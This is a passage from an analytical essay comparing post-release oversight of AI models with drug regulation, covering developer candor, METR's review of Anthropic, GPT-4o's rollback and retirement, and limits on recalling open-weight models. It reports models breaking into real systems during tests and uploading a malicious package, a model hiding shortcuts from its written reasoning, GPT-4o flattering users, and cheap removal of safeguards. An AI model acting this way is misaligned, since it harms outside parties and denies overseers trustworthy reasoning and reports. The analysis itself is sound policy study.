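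Employees quoted in the filings also disagreed. One assured a senior executive that the results were valid, and another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection is plausible, since people who know they are giving up Facebook may well expect to feel better. But Meta could have run a better study, and according to the filings it called off further work.

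These allegations come from the opposing side in a lawsuit, whose lawyers chose the quotations. They are still closer to direct evidence of motive than anything available on late drug studies. Project Mercury tested a social network, not an AI model, so it shows what one large developer may have done with unwelcome research on another product.

There is less evidence from AI itself. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research team was turning into an advocacy group, and that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this. The complaint was about research on jobs, and a company might treat research on dangerous model behavior differently.

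In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model.

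Anthropic may have misjudged a quantity that is hard to measure, so its understatement isn't proof of fear. The company also gave METR the internal data that made the criticism possible. However, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That could be true, but the redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's estimate.

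### Signs of candor

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had misbehaved by discounting signs that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, although it could have blamed the whole episode on the configuration mistake. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

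Anthropic was candid about a fault in a product, but it may not have had much choice about disclosing the incidents. The affected systems belonged to other people, who could have traced the break-ins, and OpenAI had confirmed a similar one shortly before. A company that expects outsiders to discover such incidents has good reason to disclose them first.

Google's disclosure is better evidence, because outsiders would have found the problem very hard to discover. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Developers often read this reasoning, partly to catch a model taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2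 percent to 36.4 percent.

Other developers can use this result to avoid the same mistake. Publishing it also did Google little harm, since the error supported its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Publishing a finding that a popular model was unsafe to sell would test a developer's candor much more, and none of these cases involves such a finding.

Some bad findings even help to sell a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The announcement was a warning, but it also advertised the model's power to customers. Reporting that a drug damages the liver does not help its sponsor sell it. Developers may therefore be more willing to publish evidence of dangerous abilities than evidence that a model deceives its users. The export controls that followed in June may have made them more cautious about publishing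 either.

### Faults that a developer can fix

A drug is a fixed molecule. If a study shows that it damages the liver, the sponsor can add a warning. Sometimes the sponsor can also find a safer dose, as happened with Mylotarg, but only after years of further trials. The developer of a hosted model can often change the model's behavior within days, so it has less to fear from a bad finding and can use it to fix the model.

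On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to reverse the update on April 28. It then admitted that it had not tested specifically for flattery before launch, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The fault caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but the company did not have to withdraw GPT-4o.

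An example with invented numbers shows how much a fix can change the payoff. Suppose a model will be on sale for a year and has a 40 percent chance of having a hidden fault. An unfixed fault has a 30 percent chance of causing a public incident during the year, which would cost the developer $100 million. Fixing the fault costs $5 million.

Suppose a released model has a 40 percent chance of a fault that would cost the developer an expected $30 million in damage, and that fixing it on the day of release would cost $5 million. Finding the fault that day would save the developer $25 million, so a test that reveals it is worth up to $10 million. If the fault had no fix, and finding it meant giving up $200 million in sales to avoid the $30 million in damage, the developer would expect to lose $68 million by testing. A developer in that situation is in much the same position as a drug sponsor.

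When a fault can be fixed, delay also makes a test less valuable to the developer. If the incident is equally likely at any time in the year, a test that finishes after six months is worth only $4 million, and one that finishes after ten months is worth nothing. So this developer has a reason to hurry, whereas a sponsor that is already selling a drug gains from each year of delay. But if the test would finish too late to be worth anything, the developer may as well drop it.

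Models often have even shorter lives than this. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 to software developers in February 2025 and ended their access that July. A confirmatory trial often isn't due for several years. A developer that promised a two-year study of one model's effects on its users would probably finish it after most of those users had stopped using the model.

A study of a released model could still be useful if the next model had the same fault. Developers reuse data and training methods, and the European code lets them rely on earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. But this reuse also gives developers more reason to fear a serious finding about one model, because it may cast doubt on the next model too.

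The example depends on people noticing incidents and tracing them to the model. Some harms are gradual, such as a chatbot making lonely people more dependent on it. Project Mercury looked for a harm of this kind. If nobody could ever connect the harm to the model, even a free test would lose the developer an expected $2 million, because the developer would have to pay for the fix if it found the harm. The fix might also cost far more than $5 million if the harmful behavior is part of what users like.

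A fix can also fail without anyone noticing. Google's accidental penalty made shortcuts less visible in the model's reasoning, so a developer that checked only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. A developer therefore has to test the model again after changing it. The European code requires developers to finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the earlier case for the model's safety.

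None of this helps much with an open-weight model, since its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people stop using the old one.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which gave it a legal duty to tell investors about material risks. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that can be met by either observed or expected acceleration. In an amended registration statement on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models," not on what it had observed from current ones.

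The disclosure came five days after METR published its estimate of the acceleration. The timing doesn't show whether METR's work, the share sale or Anthropic's own policy prompted it. But a company preparing to sell shares had strong reasons to include it. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

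After the sale, the duty to disclose is narrower. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, but they can sue if the silence makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that boasts about its safety testing therefore risks a lawsuit if it hides a bad result, while one that says little has more freedom to withhold it. A fault that matters a great deal to users may also be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Google.

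Securities law also deals mainly with what a company already knows. Sarepta was a listed company throughout the events described earlier, and its obligations to investors did not make it finish its trial of eteplirsen's benefit on time.

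## Whether a model in wide use can still be studied

Patients who can get a drug on prescription have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo, and people who already use an AI model have just as little reason to join a study that might take it away. But most safety tests examine only the model, so they don't need volunteers.

### Tests that need no volunteers

To test a model, a tester writes prompts, sends them to the model and scores the answers. As long as the model hasn't changed, this works as well a year after release as it did the day before release. A tester can collect thousands of answers in an afternoon, whereas the low-dose Gilenya trial enrolled about 20 patients a month.

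Such large samples can reveal rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular prompt once in 1,000 tries, a tester who repeats the prompt 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At an assumed three cents per answer, the test would cost $90.

Comparisons are also easier with models than with drugs. A tester can give the same prompts to the old and new versions of a model, and can start each conversation from scratch. A drug trial has to compare different people, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

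Outsiders can do much of this themselves. Anyone who pays can use most hosted models, and researchers tested GPT-4.1 even though OpenAI never published a system card for it. They have more freedom with an open-weight model, because they can also examine its internals and retrain it, and its developer can't cut off their access.

Unlike a drug sponsor, a developer that leaves this kind of test unfinished after release therefore can't blame a shortage of subjects. It may not have enough staff, or it may not want to know the result.

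Release also produces evidence that no one could have had before. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A tester who runs 100,000 conversations before release has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If users have ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day. Users also try things that testers never thought of. But someone still has to notice the fault, and usually only the developer can search a hosted model's conversations. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, even the developer can't see their conversations.

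Some problems appear only when many people work with a model, so testing the model alone would miss them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 software developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. However, the data don't show what the same teams would have done without AI, so they can't establish how much of the change AI caused.

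### Programmers who won't work without AI

Measuring what AI does to people requires a comparison group that works without it. METR, an independent evaluator, has run two trials of programmers' productivity, and in the second it had trouble getting programmers to work without AI. The trials measure a benefit of AI, but METR also cares about the result for safety reasons, because AI that speeds up programmers may speed up the development of more powerful AI.

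*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Programmers who were allowed AI for a task could use any AI tool or none, and otherwise they could use only ordinary tools, including search engines (some of which use AI). Most participants recorded their screens, so the researchers could check whether they followed the rules.

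Participants give up less in this design than in a placebo trial. Each programmer had to work without AI on only about half of the tasks, and METR paid $150 an hour.

Before starting, the sixteen programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. These programmers knew their projects unusually well and can't represent everyone who writes software, and Becker and colleagues don't claim they do. But the gap between what they believed and what the researchers measured is a strong reason not to replace a comparison group with a questionnaire.

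METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By February, METR (2026) considered the results unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers who did join told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI.

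| Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

(*Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original programmers as essentially unchanged, but METR's figures show a slowdown turning into a speedup. METR writes that speedup as "-18%", which may have caused the confusion.)

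An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10 percent on six of them and by 80 percent on the other four, which is a saving of 38 percent across all ten. If the programmer leaves those four out of the trial in order to use AI on them, and submits only the other six, the measured saving will be 10 percent.

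METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. Contamination also makes a real effect look smaller, but researchers can at least count the control patients who take the drug, whereas METR has no record of how long the missing tasks would have taken.

METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and tasks that it chooses itself. It could also assign each programmer to use AI on all tasks or on none. That would make it harder for programmers to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part.

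Higher pay seems the most promising of these. Paying programmers for 800 two-hour tasks would cost $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. Either amount is small for a large AI developer, so one that wanted to run this kind of study probably could. As AI becomes more useful, though, people may demand more money to give it up, and the most enthusiastic users may refuse any reasonable offer.

### Keeping a control group away from AI

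A model in wide use is easier to study when researchers control the place where people work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out biology tasks. They were studying a possible harm, since such help could also make biology easier to misuse. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

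All participants used computers that the researchers supplied. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI models on those computers and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't get help from someone outside. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 controls reported using AI occasionally to help with the study.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

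The block probably worked because participants were doing assigned tasks in a supervised laboratory. METR's programmers were working on their own projects and had their own reasons to finish quickly. Researchers can therefore still get a clean comparison after release by bringing people into a controlled setting, although the results may not apply to ordinary life. A laboratory is also a poor place to study harms that develop at home over months or years.

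### AI companions and loneliness

Loneliness is one of these slower harms, and most of what researchers know about it comes from surveys. In 2026 Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) writes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

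AI companions might make people lonelier, or lonely people might be more likely to try them. Something else, such as not having a trusted adult to talk to, could also lead to both loneliness and companion use. According to Gallup, its findings can't show which explanation is right.

Suppose AI companions have no effect on loneliness. Of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely, and half of those use an AI companion. Of the 700 who aren't lonely, 26 percent use one. Overall, 33 percent use a companion, as in the Gallup survey, but 45 percent of users are lonely, compared with 22 percent of everyone else. A survey would find this gap even though the companions had no effect, and it could find a similar gap if they had made their users slightly less lonely.

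Surveying more people wouldn't show whether AI use causes loneliness. Following the same people over time would show which came first, but a third cause, such as losing a friend, could still explain both. The most direct approach is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to use AI or not.

Enough people still don't have AI companions for researchers to run a controlled trial. Two-thirds of Gallup's respondents hadn't used AI as a companion, and nearly half of those in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI of any kind no more than a few times in the past month. Researchers could give some of these people a companion and compare them with the rest. The results would show how companions affect new users but might not apply to people who have relied on one for years.

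Researchers can study existing users by paying some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. The researchers' system blocked more than thirty popular assistants. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th.

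The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. The researchers found no clear effect on mood or overall psychological well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI companions.

As in Meta's Facebook study, participants may have felt better partly because they expected to. Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem, but people who give it up for two weeks can still expect a bigger change.

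The study also probably missed many of the people who depend on AI most, because only those willing to give it up for $40 a week could join. It isn't clear how including them would have changed the result, since the effect was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who spent more time on it each day.

Two weeks after the experiment, the treatment group was still less lonely than the control group. But only 76 percent of the treatment group and 66 percent of the control group answered the follow-up survey, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

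In the follow-up, the treatment group reported less AI use than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. This is another reason to be careful with self-reported data. Outsiders can study real use without the developer's help by asking users to share their records, although people who agree may not be typical.

### Changing versions and leaked tests

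A drug trial from 2010 is still informative about the same tablets today, but an AI study can be out of date within months. Becker and colleagues collected their data between February and June 2025, and most of their programmers used two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. By February 2026, METR believed that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than this first trial had suggested.

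Hosted models can also change without a new name, as ChatGPT's main model did in the update that made it flatter users. Suppose a tester finds dangerous answers to 5 percent of prompts in March, and another tester finds them for 2 percent in June. The model may have improved, or the second tester may have used easier prompts. Rerunning the March prompts would settle the question only if the March version were still available. Some developers sell access to fixed versions, which solves this problem until the developer retires those versions. An open-weight model stays available as long as someone keeps a copy, so outsiders can repeat an old test years later. Studies of people are harder to repeat, because a developer may retire a hosted model before researchers can recruit and follow a new group.

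Tests can also stop working because models learn the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published test questions. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but has also memorized the answers to a random quarter of the 100. It will score about 70, because it will have memorized the answers to about 10 of the 40 questions it can't solve. A safety test can fail in a similar way if the model has learned the approved answers to well-known prompts but behaves badly when users phrase the same requests differently.

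Training data that contains examples similar to a test task can distort the results, even if it doesn't contain the task itself. Becker and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which AI helped programmers write a basic web server 56 percent faster. They suspect that the training data contained many similar examples, which would have given AI an unfair advantage. Their own trial used real work that the programmers had not yet done.

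Testers can keep their questions secret, but then other researchers can't check whether the questions are any good. Testing a hosted model also sends the questions to the developer's servers, so testers have to trust the developer not to train on them. With an open-weight model, testers can run the whole test privately.

### Evidence that only the developer has

Outsiders can prompt a released model as often as they like, but they can't see how its developer trained it or what the company's more advanced models can do. METR's study of Anthropic shows that an independent evaluator can learn a lot if a developer gives it access, but may be able to publish little of what it learns.

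METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR staff use Anthropic's models for free.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Using an index that combines test scores, it estimated a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic, but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

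Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know that there is a gap and roughly where it is, which is better than having a report that only looks complete.

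The private version of Anthropic's August risk report shows why this access matters. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

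The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

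Without this kind of access, outsiders can only use what a developer chooses to publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which outsiders can't check. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

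In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

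If the evidence showed rivals how to speed up their research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But that doesn't rule out showing it in confidence to a public body that can check METR's work. The FDA routinely reviews trade secrets that it doesn't publish, and a sponsor can't get a drug approved without submitting its studies.

METR saw Anthropic's data because the company agreed to show it. A developer with more to hide could refuse, so published assessments of this kind may give too favorable a picture of the industry.

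## Whether a released AI model can be withdrawn

If testers find a serious fault in a released model, someone still has to act on it. With drugs, the FDA has often hesitated to act, as it did with midodrine. The developer of a hosted model can remove it from its own servers within about a day without asking anyone, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies.

### The April 2025 rollback

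In 2025 OpenAI twice withdrew a version of GPT-4o from its users, with very different results. The first withdrawal reversed an update that had made the model flatter people. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

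The rollback was easy because OpenAI still had an earlier version that users knew, and few of them could have come to depend on the new one in three days. It would have been much harder if every earlier version had shared the fault, or if the fault had taken a year to appear.

OpenAI released the update partly because the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The company now thinks that training on users' thumbs-up ratings probably made the flattery worse. Complaints led OpenAI to reverse the update quickly, but users who enjoy a fault may complain only after the developer removes it.

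### The August 2025 removal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no notice period. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, recorded how quickly the company reversed its decision on GPT-4o. On August 8, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, every paying user had it by default. Software developers never lost it, because OpenAI had kept it in the API, the service they use to build models into their own products.

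Ticong (2025) reported in *'We Hear You'* that some of the protesters were cancelling their subscriptions. Others described a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which the writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o partly to simplify a confusing menu, so the reversal doesn't show that the company would restore a model it considered dangerous. But shortly before the launch, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then restored the model because users, some of them very attached to it, asked for it back.

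One critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. That may be true of some users, but it can't be the whole explanation, since others wanted the model for creative work and people also protest when companies discontinue harmless products.

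### How GPT-4o finally left

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in 2026 and didn't bring it back. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI had tried to give its newer models some of the warmth that people missed.

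If the figure of a tenth of a percent applied to the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in August 2025, it would mean about 700,000 people. Some of them began building their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Developers are losing GPT-4o more slowly. The API dates below come from two versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

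| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI began removing it from ChatGPT |
| August 12, 2025 | All paying users had it back |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again |
| February 17, 2026 | The version tuned for chat left the API |
| October 23, 2026 | The original version from May 2024 left the API |
| January 14, 2027 | The last two dated versions of the main model are due to leave |

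Removing one hosted model will have taken OpenAI more than 17 months from the first attempt, although it could technically have done it in a day.

Some users were still campaigning over GPT-4o in October 2026. 量子位 describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. Its author complained that the company considered the model too outdated to keep running but too valuable to release. Publishing the weights would give these users what they want, but it would make GPT-4o impossible to withdraw if someone later found a serious fault in it.

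A popular drug gains defenders as long as doctors keep prescribing it. GPT-4o, by contrast, lost most of its users within six months, after OpenAI made a newer model the default. A developer that wants to withdraw a faulty model can often wait for its users to leave, but waiting does not protect the people exposed to the fault in the meantime.

### Retirement as routine

Developers routinely retire models for reasons unrelated to safety. In November 2026, OpenAI listed more than thirty models and versions scheduled for removal from its API by the following April, and recommended a replacement for each. GPT-5 was due for removal on December 11, sixteen months after its launch. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

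Customers do object to withdrawals. On OpenAI's developer forum, one asked the company to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter." Another complained that OpenAI was removing GPT-4o from the API without the required notice. That complaint looks justified, since OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and gave three. Its policy allows less notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI gave no such reason here.

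Still, users who expect their model to be retired within a year or two are probably easier to move to a replacement than patients who expect to take a drug for life. Because users expect retirements, a developer can also withdraw a faulty model quietly by bringing forward a retirement it would have announced anyway. The public would be safer, but outsiders might never learn of the fault or think to check the replacement for it.

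### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's files can run it on their own computers, without an internet connection and without contacting the developer. If the developer deletes the originals, the copies keep working, and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere. People can also retrain a copy on their own data, rename it and build it into another product.

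A drug recall can succeed even if it misses some bottles, because patients use up the tablets and the rest expire. Model files don't get used up or expire, and one surviving copy is enough to supply everybody again.

The developer can't rely on the model's safeguards either. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) describes the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer found that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the report, removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it ran on servers the company controlled, but no one can now restrict Zhipu's model that way.

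Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and issued a report in November 2026. They warn that if the models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They compare the models to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace.

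That comparison probably overstates the work for any one company, because replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from towers. The chairmen write in the foreword that replacing one "can take months of work." IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told the chairmen it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

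Withdrawing a model from the whole economy may still take years, because companies don't always disclose which models they use. Anysphere built a flagship model for its Cursor programming tool on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families without paying any of their developers, so there were no payments to trace. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

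Their main concerns are national security and dependence on China, although they also argue that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. If the government banned a model because of a safety fault, it would face the same practical problem. Law-abiding companies would mostly comply, at some cost, but criminals with a copy would keep using it.

### When governments have cut off access

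Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority announced an order barring OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected to how OpenAI had collected training data and to the lack of age checks to protect children from unsuitable answers. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and reopened it on April 28, after adding privacy controls and an age check.

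ChatGPT already had users who depended on it when Italy blocked it four months after its release. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days of the block. Output then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around such blocks.

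The same authority acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on January 30, 2025, after the companies behind it replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so Italians could still download and run them without sending any data to China.

The blocks on Grok, xAI's chatbot, were more clearly about harm. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access after people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. All three had restored it by early February, after promises of better safeguards.

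The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who controls a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The military had up to six months to switch. It used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

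| Action | Main concern | About safety? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Personal data | Partly, because of children | Access returned in four weeks |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Personal data | No | Published weights stayed available |
| Three countries and Grok, 2026 | Sexualized images | Yes | Access returned within about three weeks |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Limits on military use | No | Up to six months to switch, then court cases |

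A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A developer's control over a hosted model lets it repair or withdraw the model after release, but an important customer may see that control as a reason to prefer a model that nobody else can change.

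The Italian and Asian authorities moved within weeks, whereas the FDA took years over midodrine. They could act quickly partly because a block on a hosted model is easy to lift. A mistaken block deprives users of the model for a few weeks, but a drug that leaves the market may never return. The authorities could also point to visible harm or a suspected breach of the law. None of them blocked a model because its developer had failed to finish a safety test.

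### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Office has the clearest legal power to remove a model for safety reasons. It can fine developers and have a model taken off the market, as Gao notes. A European Commission spokesman said on September 11, 2026, that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

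As of December 5, 2026, the AI Office had not ordered any developer to withdraw a model. On August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, it sent developers its first formal requests for information. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their name suggests.

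In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Its AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. If the Act doesn't cover such a model, the office may have no power over it until the developer puts it on the market.

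On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the office was preparing its first formal cases, against the same two companies, and could open them that month or in January. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) mentions fines as the possible penalty. By preparing cases after four months with so few staff, the office has shown it is willing to act, but nobody yet knows whether it would order a popular model withdrawn.

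The EU's AI Office may act too late to withdraw some models. It can't enforce the rules against models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, and OpenAI plans to have retired every main version of GPT-4o by then. For an open-weight model, the office could order the developer to take down the original files and punish a refusal, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

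### Where reluctance should be strongest

No regulator has yet had to decide whether to withdraw a widely used model permanently because of a safety fault. The rest of this section is therefore inference from the cases above.

The cost of switching should matter most in deciding how quickly to withdraw a model. Suppose a fault does $1 million of damage a month. If a regulator cuts the model off at once, its users lose $10 million while they look for a replacement. With six months' notice they lose only $2 million, but the fault does another $6 million of damage, so giving notice is better by $2 million. If the fault does $2 million of damage a month, the total loss with notice rises to $14 million and the regulator should act immediately. Users with a close substitute might lose only $500,000 from an immediate cutoff, so the regulator would have little reason to wait in either case.

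Regulators are therefore likely to be least reluctant to withdraw models with close substitutes, such as those behind most of DoorDash's uses, and very reluctant to withdraw models built deep into many companies' work. DoorDash estimated that replacing its embedded model would take six months, and the Pentagon's deadline was also six months. A regulator that had to give thousands of companies that long would face objections from many of them, and possibly from other parts of its own government.

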